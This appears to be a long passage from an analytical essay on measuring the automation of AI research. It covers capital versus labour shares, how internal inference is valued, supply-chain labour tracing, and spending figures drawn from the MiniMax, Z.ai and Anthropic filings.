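| Distribution of compute | Computing operations used for each stage of training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and serving customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of AI researchers, by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

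A shift of computing towards internal inference would suggest more automation, especially if internal inference grew faster than the computing that serves customers, because a company that is simply growing would probably need more of both. Falling headcount could also suggest automation. But according to the paper, people are likely to become more valuable before full automation because AI makes each of them more productive, so headcount could hold steady or rise.

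According to the ratings, a company can publish its capital share fairly comfortably, but separating inference from training requires data on how it distributes its compute, which is more sensitive. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even how much compute they used for their main training runs.

The paper therefore advises governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and names both the capital share and the distribution of compute as good candidates. Statistical agencies already handle company data this way in R&D surveys. But only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so industry totals would protect their data poorly. Suppose one company spends 1,000 on R&D with a capital share of 66 per cent, and another spends 100 with a share of 30 per cent. Their combined share is 63 per cent, which is close to the larger company's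 share and reveals almost nothing about the smaller one's. If the government also published total R&D spending and the total spent on capital, either company could subtract its own numbers to find its rival's.

Companies might also understate automation for fear of regulation, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to corroborate the figures. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing, and plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor such measures. Outsiders working from public sources can do much less. For example, Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

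### What carries over from the national accounts

Treating R&D as investment does not help to calculate the capital share. Statisticians capitalise research after they have added up its costs, and none of the later steps divides the total between spending on people and spending on machines. If research that cost 1,000 depreciates at 25 per cent a year, it is worth 750 a year later, but there is no sensible way to say how much of that 750 is salaries.

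The useful part of the method is an earlier step, in which statisticians list the costs they add up. The list's headings are too broad for AI research because they put rented computing under purchases from other producers and owned computing under the use of the company's own assets. A more detailed list would solve this problem.

### A laboratory that spends 1,000

Suppose an AI laboratory has these costs in a year:

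| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff | 250 |
| Outside data labellers | 50 |
| Rented computing: experiments | 420 |
| Rented computing: final training runs | 60 |
| Rented computing: internal inference | 120 |
| Use of owned hardware | 60 |
| Other costs | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,000** |

The laboratory uses its own hardware for experiments, and the 60 covers a year's depreciation and the return on the money invested in it. All the internal inference is for research.

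The numbers are invented, but final training runs probably take a small part of research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the share was 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. No similar estimate supports the figure of 120 for internal inference.

The same ledger gives very different figures for capital and labour:

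| What the figure measures | Costs included | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All computing (the proposed measure) | 660 | 66% |
| Use of assets that the laboratory owns | 60 | 6% |
| Computing that does researchers' work | 120 | 12% |
| The laboratory's own staff | 250 | 25% |
| Staff and outside data labellers | 300 | 30% |

The 66 and 6 per cent figures differ because national accountants count only the hardware the laboratory owns as its capital. If it bought all its chips instead of renting them, the 6 per cent would rise to about 66 per cent with no change in the research.

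Labour's share is 25 per cent, or 30 per cent if it includes the data labellers, who work on the research but are on another firm's payroll. Part of the 50 pays for that firm's software and profit, so 30 per cent is slightly too high. The choice affects the version in the blog post but not the paper's formula, which includes the labellers in total spending either way. If the blog post's version is computing as a share of computing and labour together, the result is 73 per cent with staff alone and 69 per cent with the labellers included.

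The capital share also depends somewhat on what counts as R&D. Leaving out the final training runs, because they make a product, lowers it from 66 to 64 per cent. If final runs took 22.6 per cent of the computing, as estimated for MiniMax, the share with those runs left out would be 60 per cent. Leaving out the labellers' work as routine would raise the share from 66 to 69 per cent.

Incomplete records can matter just as much. Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai's published figure for R&D computing covers fees to outside suppliers but not the hardware Z.ai owns. If Z.ai counted that hardware in the total but not in its computing costs, its capital share would be 60 per cent.

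### Laboratory apparatus and automated researchers

The difference between 66 and 12 per cent matters most for measuring automation. Most of the laboratory's computing is research apparatus, and an observatory that spends most of its budget on a telescope has not automated astronomy. Likewise, the 540 that the laboratory spends on experiments and training runs, including its own hardware, automates none of its researchers' work. Only the 120 for internal inference pays for work that a researcher might otherwise do.

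If the laboratory used no AI in its research and its other costs stayed the same, it would spend 540 of a total of 880 on computing. Its capital share would be 61 per cent, only five points lower than before. The 66 per cent share would therefore be a very inaccurate estimate of the extent of automation.

Some economists build this distinction into their models. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models production with three inputs: physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour". It averages human and artificial labour, giving artificial labour more weight as automation spreads, and then combines this average with physical capital. Artificial labour can therefore replace people directly, while physical capital is used alongside both.

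In the ledger, internal inference is artificial labour and the rest of the computing is physical capital. Internal inference as a share of spending on staff and internal inference may therefore be a more useful measure of automation. The laboratory spends 370 on the two, of which 32 per cent goes to inference. Including the data labellers lowers the figure to 29 per cent. This ratio still compares only costs, and a cheap AI system might do a far larger share of the work than its share of the spending.

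Using the wrong share could also distort forecasts of whether AI progress will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research effort increases when AI models improve. In one version of their calculation, the increase depends on inference's share of R&D spending:

increase in research effort = γ × inference's share of R&D spending

Here γ measures how much a better model adds to the work of AI researchers, compared with running more of them. The paper uses earlier research to estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also calculates, very roughly, that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each point raised research effort by at least 15 per cent.

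With the ledger's 12 per cent for inference, each point raises research effort by 1.8 to 3.6 per cent, far below the threshold. Mistakenly using the whole 66 per cent would give 10 to 20 per cent. That error would change the answer from a clear no to a maybe, only by counting laboratory apparatus as researchers.

### When thinking replaces experiments

Apparatus and AI researchers can partly substitute for each other. An AI system that thinks longer before each experiment may choose better experiments, so the laboratory needs to run fewer.

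*TasteVal* (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 5.0, an Anthropic model, as an automated researcher at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and then in a setup that used still more inference. The model used experimental computing more efficiently as its inference increased. Compared with maximum effort, the last setup was 1.38 times as efficient and raised the total cost by 53 per cent. That efficiency gain is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement.

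Suppose the laboratory spends 60 more on inference and 60 less on experiments. Inference rises from 12 to 18 per cent of R&D spending, but the capital share stays at 66 per cent because both are computing costs.

Much larger shifts could also go unnoticed. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of the company's research computing used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The announcement doesn't give the share, but it must have started at 1 per cent or less, since no share can exceed 100 per cent. In the invented laboratory, internal inference is 18 per cent of computing. Before a 100-fold increase, it would have been about 0.2 per cent, or just over 1 out of 660. If experiments had used the rest of the computing six months earlier, the capital share would have been 66 per cent at both dates.

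Over the same six months, the number of tokens that AI agents processed inside OpenAI grew only about 22-fold. The two figures cover different things, since the token count appears to include agents in departments such as sales and finance. Larger models or longer reasoning may also have used more computing per token. OpenAI warns that neither figure measures research progress on its own.

### Recording what the chips are used for

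Inference covers all running of a trained model, and some of it is experimental apparatus. A model is the object of the experiment when a laboratory runs it on test questions to measure its performance, but it is doing a researcher's job when it debugs the test program. Laboratories also run models to generate training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, uses a great deal of inference. Counting all of this as automated research would overstate the 12 per cent, so companies need to classify computing by its purpose.

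In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database that could supply much of this information. For every job on their chips, companies would log the type of job, the user, the kind of chip and the number of chip-hours. Job types include R&D, internal inference, external inference and monitoring. An AI researcher's coding agent belongs in R&D but the sales department's does not, and the user's identity would help to tell them apart.

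Such a log would also provide the link between spending and the distribution of compute, which Chan and colleagues want companies to report in computing operations. A chip costs the same per hour whether it is busy or waiting for data. The formula that Denain and Wu use to estimate training costs shows the connection:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's maximum operations per hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

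Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a job achieves. It tends to be higher in final training runs than in experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Inference also tends to have lower utilisation than training. With some plausible values, the laboratory's rented computing would look like this:

| Use | Spending | Assumed utilisation | Share of spending | Share of operations |
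|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 420 | 15% | 70% | 68% |
| Final training runs | 60 | 30% | 10% | 19% |
| Internal inference | 120 | 10% | 20% | 13% |

Multiplying the computing bill by inference's share of operations would give 77 instead of 120, an error of more than a third. Allocating the bill by chip-hours avoids this error, as long as the company adjusts for differences in chip costs.

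Figures for a typical employee can't replace a full log. In a September 2026 report, OpenAI charted the median researcher's daily use of coding agents (Willison 2026). Multiplying that median by the number of researchers could badly underestimate total use if a few heavy users account for most of it.

### Three ways to value internal inference

Even with a perfect log, a laboratory would have to choose how to value the inference. The 120 in the ledger is what the computing cost. The laboratory could instead use the price customers pay for the same model, or the pay of the people who would otherwise have done the work.

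Computing cost has the advantage that the ledger adds up to what the laboratory spent. It leaves out the past research that created the model, as the national accounts appear to do. It also falls when inference becomes more efficient. OpenAI reports such savings from better use of its hardware and from agents that repeat less work, and one of its models made several of the improvements autonomously. If the laboratory halved the computing cost of the same inference, inference would fall from 12 to 6 per cent of R&D spending and the capital share would fall from 66 to 64 per cent. Both measures would indicate less automation even though AI was doing just as much of the work.

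Using the market price would make the spending of a laboratory that runs its own model comparable to that of one that buys access from a competitor. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* uses this method, valuing the agents that OpenAI's researchers use at the prices software developers pay. This works well for measuring growth, because multiplying every month's cost by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. It would work less well if the company cut its prices during the period.

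The amount at any one time is much harder to establish, because customers don't all pay the same price. OpenAI charged developers $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million tokens of output for its most capable GPT-5.6 model. But agents often send a model the same text repeatedly, and repeated input gets a 90 per cent discount. Suppose an agent sends 10 million tokens, 9 million of them repeated, and receives 200,000. This would cost $56 at full price, but about $17 with the discount and a small surcharge for storing the new text.

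Subscriptions widen the range further. According to 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a report on a discussion at the research firm SemiAnalysis, a $200 monthly subscription can buy use worth $8,000 to $12,000 at developers' prices. The report also gives a gross margin of over 85 per cent on sales to developers, which would make the price nearly seven times the cost or more. But it says AI companies lose money even on subscribers who use only 5 to 10 per cent of their allowance. That would require computing to cost roughly 17 to 50 per cent of the developers' price, so the price might be only two to six times the cost.

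The market price probably overstates what the inference is worth to the laboratory. Its researchers decide how much to use knowing that the computing costs 120. If they had to pay several times as much, they would use less.

Replacement pay comes closest to the everyday meaning of automation, but it requires an estimate of how much work the AI did. That estimate can come from researchers' own reports of how much more they get done with AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported getting 1.4 to 2 times as much done. They also cite one in which Anthropic's researchers reported about 4 times as much, but consider that figure very likely too high. If AI doubles what the laboratory's staff can do, replacing the AI would take another 250 in pay.

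The choice of value changes the result dramatically:

| How the laboratory values internal inference | Value | Total R&D cost | Inference's share | Staff's share | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | 120 | 1,000 | 12% | 25% | 66% |
| Market price, three times the cost | 360 | 1,240 | 29% | 20% | 73% |
| Market price, with an 85% margin | 800 | 1,680 | 48% | 15% | 80% |
| Replacement pay, staff 1.4 times as productive | 100 | 980 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
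| Replacement pay, staff twice as productive | 250 | 1,130 | 22% | 22% | 70% |
| Replacement pay, staff 4 times as productive | 750 | 1,630 | 46% | 15% | 79% |

Inference's share ranges from 10 to 48 per cent for the same chips, employees and research. At the lowest estimate of productivity, inference cost more than the pay it replaced. The laboratory might be wasting money or investing in tools it expects to improve. Its staff might also be underestimating how much AI helps them.

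Replacement pay has a deeper problem, because cheap AI changes how much work a laboratory chooses to do. A researcher might ask agents to write fifty versions of a program overnight, knowing that most will be useless. The laboratory would never have hired fifty programmers to do this, so valuing the work at fifty programmers' pay greatly exaggerates what the AI replaced. And if a laboratory tried to hire several times as many researchers, researchers' pay would probably rise.

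Computing cost is the best choice for a ledger of spending, because a company can check it against bills and its own hardware records. The other values are estimates of what the work was worth, so adding them to the ledger would mix estimates with actual spending. Efficiency gains can lower computing cost and make it look as if the company is automating less, so it could also report how many tokens its research agents used. Token counts would still be an incomplete measure of the agents' work, since a better model can do more with each token.

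## Rented computing and the labour in its supply chain

Part of a laboratory's bill for rented computing pays for labour, including the technicians who run the data centre and, through the price of the chips, the engineers who designed and made them. The capital share of AI R&D spending includes the whole bill, although national accountants count none of it as the laboratory's capital because the laboratory is buying a service.

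### Owning and renting the same chips

Suppose two laboratories do identical research at a cost of 100 each, including 30 for researchers. One rents its computing from a cloud provider for 70. The other has its own data centre, where technicians cost 14 and a year's use of the chips and buildings costs 56.

| | Renter | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pay | 30 | 30 |
| Data-centre technicians' pay | – | 14 |
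| Use of owned chips and buildings | – | 56 |
| Rented computing | 70 | – |
| Cost of the research | 100 | 100 |
| Value added by the laboratory | 30 | 100 |
| Capital's share of value added | 0% | 56% |

Statisticians subtract the renter's 70 as an intermediate input, which leaves only pay in the laboratory's value added. The 56 of capital income appears in the provider's accounts instead. The combined accounts of the renter and its provider match the owner's, and GDP is the same in both cases. But anyone who compared only the laboratories would conclude that the owner relies heavily on capital and the renter uses none.

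The renter and the owner are closer when compared by computing's share of R&D spending. Computing makes up 70 per cent of the renter's spending. It also makes up 70 per cent of the owner's if the owner counts its technicians as a computing cost, but 56 per cent if it counts them as staff.

A change of contract can also raise capital's share of a laboratory's value added, even if the same chips run in the same building. Under the 2025 SNA, as Bontadini and colleagues describe it, a contract is a financial lease if the customer has long-term, dedicated use of cloud hardware and bears the operating risk. Statisticians then treat the customer as having invested in the hardware. If the renter leased its chips on those terms, and the use of the chips made up 40 of its bill of 70, its value added would rise from 30 to 70, and capital's share of that from zero to 57 per cent. Software licences of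 a year or more also count as the customer's assets, even if the software runs in the cloud. Ordinary pay-per-use access, which is how most firms buy AI services, remains an intermediate input.

Bontadini and colleagues are mainly concerned with firms that use AI in their everyday business. The paper proposes treating such a firm's payments for cloud AI as rent for a "shadow" stock of capital that the firm's own accounts don't show:

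corrected ratio of AI capital income to pay = (recorded AI capital income + payments for cloud AI) ÷ pay

For an insurer with a payroll of 100, AI capital income of 10 and a cloud AI bill of 20, counting the bill as AI capital income would raise the ratio of that income to payroll from 0.1 to 0.3. The provider's recorded capital income is too high by the same 20, so the errors roughly cancel in economy-wide totals, unless providers earn extra profits from market power.

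The paper doesn't apply this correction to AI developers. For them, rented computing is an input to making a model, and the accounts correctly treat it as one. The correction would also be too crude for measuring labour and capital in research, because it counts the whole payment as capital income even though the provider pays its staff out of it. Separating labour from capital requires a breakdown of the provider's costs.

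### Following the payment back to wages

Statistical agencies publish input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives a recipe for a dollar's worth of its product. The labour in that dollar is then

labour content = the industry's own wages + sum of (spending on each input × that input's labour content)

with every amount measured per dollar of output.

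Take the laboratory that rents. Suppose the cloud provider's costs are 20 per cent wages, 50 per cent capital income and 30 per cent chips, and the chip maker's are 40 per cent wages and 60 per cent capital income. It is easiest to start at the far end of the chain:

- A dollar of chips contains 40 cents of labour.
- A dollar of computing contains 20 cents of the provider's wages, plus 40 per cent of the 30 cents that it spends on chips. That makes 32 cents.
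- A dollar of research contains 30 cents of the laboratory's own pay, plus 32 per cent of the 70 cents that it spends on computing. That makes 52.4 cents.

Labour's total share is therefore 52.4 per cent, and a capital share of 70 per cent has become 47.6 per cent.

This calculation treats chips as an ordinary purchase, like electricity. The national accounts treat them as fixed assets, so a standard input-output table doesn't list them among the provider's inputs. Their 30 per cent appears instead as depreciation, within the provider's gross operating surplus. Tracing costs through a standard table would therefore stop at the provider's wages and put labour's share at 44 per cent, the same as for the laboratory that owns its data centre.

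A known weakness of traditional tables is that they leave out the flow of capital goods between industries. Ding pointed this out in remarks recorded by the US National Academies, adding that the tables' figure for value added doesn't separate labour from capital or R&D. *Endogenizing Capital in the Value Added Analysis of Trade* gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company that makes the lithography machines used to manufacture chips. The Netherlands supplies few of the materials that go into chips, so the usual figures barely show its part in making them. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025, so the gap is large for AI.

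### Tracing depreciation to the people who built the machines

A second table can fill the gap by showing which industries made the assets that each industry wears out in a year. *AI industrial takeoff* (2026), a study of how fast an automated economy could grow, builds one for the United States from BEA's data on fixed assets. Such a table links the chips that the provider wears out to the chip maker's wages, which gives the 52.4 per cent.

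There is no reason to stop at the chips. Suppose the provider's capital income of 50 includes 10 of depreciation on buildings and cooling equipment, and 60 per cent of what those cost went on wages. Suppose also that the chip maker's capital income of 60 includes 20 of depreciation on its machines, and that the machine maker's costs are 50 per cent wages, 40 per cent capital income and 10 per cent chips. Making chips now requires machines, and making machines requires chips, so the chain has no far end to start from. The two labour contents have to be solved together:

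chips = 0.40 + 0.20 × machines

machines = 0.50 + 0.10 × chips

A dollar of chips then contains 51 cents of labour and a dollar of machines 55 cents. The laboratory's figures change as follows:

| Whose wages count as labour | Labour | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own staff | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Also the cloud provider's staff | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Also the people who made the chips | 52.4% | 47.6% |
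| Also the people who made the buildings and the chip maker's machines | 58.9% | 41.1% |

For a whole economy there is one such equation for each industry, and a computer solves them all at once:

ℓ = w(I − A − D)⁻¹

Here ℓ is the list of labour contents, w the wages per dollar of output, A the table of purchases, D the table of depreciation, and I the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The standard calculation is the same but without D.

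The result depends on how long the assets last. *AI industrial takeoff* assumes that a server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000 and earns about $140,000 a year in rent. If the server loses its value evenly over six years, depreciation is 33 per cent of the rent, close to the 30 per cent in the example. Over four years, it is 49 per cent. If the provider's wages stay at 20 per cent and the tracing stops at the chips, labour's share is 53 per cent with the six-year life and 58 per cent with the four-year life. Chips that become obsolete sooner make the research look more labour-intensive, because each year of research uses up more of the chip makers' work.

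The national accounts treat chip designs as R&D assets, but *AI industrial takeoff* counts only equipment and structures as capital, so a calculation from its tables would leave out the designers' labour. If 15 of the chip maker's 60 were depreciation on past designs, and people accounted for 70 per cent of the cost of those designs, the average for American business R&D, labour's share would rise by about two more percentage points.

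### The network-adjusted capital share

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies this kind of tracing to whole industries. Two of its twelve indicators of whether AI is transforming the American economy use the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately pays for value added by capital instead of labour, "all the way down the supply chain". One indicator tracks this share for electronics manufacturing, and the other tracks the highest share in any sector.

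Philip Trammell, an economist on the team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that the share for American computer and electronic products was around 50 per cent and very stable. This is close to the 47.6 per cent in the worked example only by coincidence, since Trammell's figure covers an industry that makes many products besides AI chips, while the example uses invented costs for one laboratory's research. The methods may also differ, because the published definition doesn't specify how to treat depreciation, although Trammell's explanation does include the labour that went into the machines.

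When the lab updated its readings in July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any sector was also flat, and below a peak from earlier in the century. The lab classed both as neutral evidence. It classed the ordinary capital share of national income as strong evidence of transformation because that share was still rising. The test compares recent readings with each indicator's level in 2010, so a series that has climbed steadily since then can count as strong evidence without speeding up.

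The lab measures changes in these shares on a logit scale, which is based on the ratio of capital to labour. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent, because each roughly doubles that ratio. The scale suits this indicator because its most important value is 100 per cent. At that point, according to the lab, capital can fully reproduce itself, with machines making the machines that make the product and no stage needing paid human work.

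Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulating capital has brought diminishing returns because extra hammers are of little use without extra hands. If capital could reproduce itself without labour, accumulation alone could sustain growth, and better technology could permanently raise the growth rate. This reproduction could happen across a long supply chain rather than within a single factory. *AI industrial takeoff* estimates that if robots and AI systems did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced, output would double every nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories ran.

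The simple capital share can't show how near that point is. If the laboratory in the example replaced all its researchers with AI systems and spent the whole 100 on computing, its simple capital share would be 100 per cent. But people would still receive 32 per cent of the money, or 41 per cent with the buildings and the chip maker's machines included, because the laboratory would still depend on technicians, chip engineers and builders. If the chip maker instead automated half its work and its wages fell from 40 to 20 per cent of costs, the traced capital share would rise from 47.6 to 51.8 per cent, while the laboratory's simple share would stay at 70 per cent.

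The simple share is more relevant to who does the research, while the network-adjusted share is more relevant to whether research could continue and expand without people anywhere in the supply chain. Neither predicts how national income will be divided. Trammell pointed out in the interview that even if the capital share of some products reached 100 per cent, people might quickly have enough of them and spend most of their money on services that they want a human to perform. Capital's share of the whole economy could then fall. He thinks it more likely that new kinds of automated products would keep attracting spending.

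People might still matter even if capital's share were just below 100 per cent. If one dollar in a hundred paid for engineers whom no machine could replace, production could not expand far without more of them. Companies would compete for the few available and bid up their pay, which would raise labour's share.

### Old tables, imports and profits

Detailed input-output tables are published slowly, so *AI industrial takeoff*, written in 2026, uses American tables for 2017, which divide the economy into about 400 industries. The tables show data processing and hosting companies spending 0.8 per cent of their revenue on electricity, which the paper replaces with 3.8 per cent to represent large AI data centres. Capital figures were available for only about 70 broad industries, so the paper gives each detailed industry the equipment needs of its group. BEA's detailed tables also assume one mix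 of inputs for all research, so it is better to trace the costs of AI research from a laboratory's own spending records and use the tables only for its suppliers.

Many of those suppliers are abroad. An American table records what a provider pays for imported chips but not what the foreign factory pays its workers, so the analyst has to find foreign data or assume that the factory resembles an American one. In the example, if wages made up between 20 and 60 per cent of the chip maker's costs, labour's total share would be between 48 and 57 per cent. Linked tables for many countries help, but cloud computing is hard to locate. Bontadini and colleagues cite international guidance from October 2025 that recommends recording cloud services according to who paid whom, because providers move work between sites and often neither customers nor statisticians can tell where the computers are.

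Even with perfect tables, profits would complicate the split between labour and capital. Chen, Los and Timmer (2018), in *Factor Incomes in Global Value Chains*, follow products across borders and calculate what is left of the final price after payments for labour and physical capital at every stage. A simple split between labour and capital counts this remainder as capital, whether it rewards a valuable design or comes from a shortage. Patel noted in the same interview that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier. If rents in the example rose by 20 per cent and the provider kept the extra money as profit, then without any new automation the simple capital share would rise from 70 to 74 per cent and the traced share from 48 to 54 per cent.

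The tables also give average costs, while self-reproduction depends on the cost of additional computing. A provider that adds a second hall of servers may need few extra technicians. If wages were 5 per cent of the cost of the additional computing instead of 20 per cent, and capital income made up the difference, that computing would contain 17 cents of labour per dollar instead of 32. But if electricians and chip engineers were already scarce, the provider and its suppliers might have to pay them much more to expand, and the additional computing could contain more labour than the average.

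## What company disclosures show about pay and computing

Tracing the labour behind rented computing requires AI companies' own spending records, which they rarely publish. The main exceptions are companies preparing to sell shares to the public, which must publish detailed accounts first. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic filed for an American listing that October.

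### MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI compiled these figures from the two Chinese prospectuses. They cover the first three quarters of 2025 for MiniMax and the first half for Z.ai.

| Million dollars | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for R&D | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for customers | 38 | 9 |
| All staff | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | 86 | 48 |
| Total costs | 314 | 312 |

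Computing makes up 75 per cent of combined spending on R&D computing and staff at MiniMax, and 72 per cent at Z.ai. American businesses, by contrast, spend about 70 per cent of their R&D money on people.

These percentages differ from the capital share that Chan and colleagues propose. Staff costs include salespeople and administrators, which understates computing's share. But "everything else" probably includes some research costs, such as purchased data, and leaving them out overstates it. If all staff costs and all of "everything else" were for research, the capital share would be 51 per cent at MiniMax and 60 per cent at Z.ai. If only half the staff costs and none of "everything else" were for research, it would be 86 per cent at MiniMax and 84 per cent at Z.ai.

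The mismatch arises because international accounting standards require a company to disclose its total employee costs, but not how much of that was for research. Epoch AI took the staff figures from the accountants' reports at the back of the prospectuses and the R&D computing figures from the main text.

Even the computing figures are hard to reconcile. Denain and Wu, who also work from the prospectuses, put MiniMax's R&D computing at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, slightly less than Epoch AI's figure for the last nine of those months. They put Z.ai's at $216 million for the year to June 2025. Subtracting the table's figure for the first half of 2025 leaves only $33 million for the second half of 2024. Z.ai's spending may have risen more than fivefold in six months, but a difference in definitions is at least as likely.

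People's share is somewhat larger in an older estimate. In 2024 work cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Cottier and co-authors put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. Pay for all staff makes up 25 per cent of pay and computing combined at MiniMax and 28 per cent at Z.ai. The comparison is weak evidence of a trend, because Cottier and co-authors estimated the cost of particular models, not a company's whole research budget, and did so before coding agents were widely used.

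### How much went to final training runs

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of R&D computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. They compared the spending in the prospectuses with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, because a company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it. The 9.6 per cent for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $500 million out of $5 billion.

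The estimated cost of a run depends heavily on the assumed price per chip-hour and the assumed utilisation, which is the chips' actual speed as a share of their maximum. Suppose a run needs 10²⁴ operations on H800s, the Nvidia chips that Denain and Wu assume. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, it takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Their main assumptions are utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put the cost of the same run between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

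For reinforcement learning they assume lower speeds, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. Using the appendix range would roughly triple the cost of that stage of training.

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model about which the company disclosed little. Denain and Wu's 90 per cent range for its training cost is $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would account for 12.2 per cent of MiniMax's R&D computing, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. This estimate is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo from the training costs but not from total R&D computing.

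A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments and so spend a larger proportion on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. The evidence that final runs take a minority of the money is much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that Morrison and co-authors found similar proportions for the OLMo 3 family of models.

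The classification of final runs therefore affects the capital share less than the missing detail on staff does. If the runs were classed as product development and left out, computing's share of the two items would fall from 75 to 70 per cent at MiniMax and from 72 to 69 per cent at Z.ai.

### Anthropic in 2025

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports from late 2025. It counted the reported $4.1 billion spent on training models as R&D computing. A reported gross margin of 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion implied that serving customers cost another $2.7 billion. That left $2.9 billion of the $9.7 billion in total costs for staff and everything else, which Epoch AI could not separate. If all of that $2.9 billion was for research, computing was 59 per cent of R&D spending, the minimum share on these figures. If half of it was for research, the share was 74 per cent.

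Anthropic published its own figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and amended a week later. They include an expense called "compute and infrastructure". *Anthropic*, Sacra's analyst profile of the company, puts this expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue in the fourth quarter was 0.69 times computing costs, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Sacra's revenue figures put that quarter's sales at $2.0 billion, so computing must have cost about $3.0 billion.

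That makes $7.3 billion for the year, against $6.8 billion from the press reports, so the reports were fairly accurate on total computing. The comparison also indicates that the expense covers research as well as serving customers, which alone would have cost far less. The comparison doesn't show whether the reports divided the money correctly between the two.

### Anthropic in 2026

The filing gives more detail on 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half, and Sacra gives the third quarter. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) provide operating results and adjusted profit margins. Some of the figures below are calculated from these sources.

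| Billion dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All operating costs | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Computing's share of all operating costs | 53% | 53% | 56% |
| Computing's share without stock pay and charitable charges | 63% | 59% | 68% |

None of these percentages is the capital share of R&D, because computing and staff costs both include work for customers. But they do show how much any such share depends on how pay is counted. Anthropic's adjusted results exclude stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, which together came to about $3.1 billion in the third quarter. About $2.0 billion of that was for matching employees' donations, so stock pay was roughly $1.1 billion. Donations are not a research cost, and removing them alone would put computing at 64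 per cent of third-quarter costs. The adjusted results also exclude stock pay, which raises computing's share to 68 per cent.

The $1.1 billion may also greatly understate what employees received, because share awards generally stay in the accounts at their value when granted. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. If the awards behind the third-quarter figure had tripled in value since they were granted, counting them at their new value would lower computing's share from 64 to 56 per cent.

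A stock market listing can distort the figures further. Private companies often grant shares that employees can keep only if the company lists. The company records no expense for these shares until it lists, then records all the expense for work already done in a single quarter. Pay could look like a much larger part of research spending in that quarter than in the quarters before or after.

In its amended filing, Anthropic attributes the third-quarter operating loss mainly to the donation charges and to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts. If it cost 50 per cent more, the same capacity under multi-year contracts would have cost $1.7 billion less.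 Computing would then have made up 59 per cent of costs excluding the donations, instead of 64 per cent.

Anthropic is also changing how it gets computing. Tully reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while its capital spending was only $482 million, so it was renting nearly everything. It now plans to buy the chips for some data centres that other companies will operate. Chips and other equipment make up around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, and once Anthropic owns them, that cost will appear in its accounts as depreciation. American rules also treat some long leases as financing. Companies record part of the payment on such a lease as interest, outside operating costs, so the computing expense can fall even if the company uses the same chips for the same research.

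Signed contracts can't substitute for figures on actual spending. Sacra puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from October 2026. The amount due in those twelve months is 1.8 times the annualized computing expense for the third quarter. But the commitments cover customers' use as well as research, and companies don't publish a matching figure for the salaries they expect to pay.

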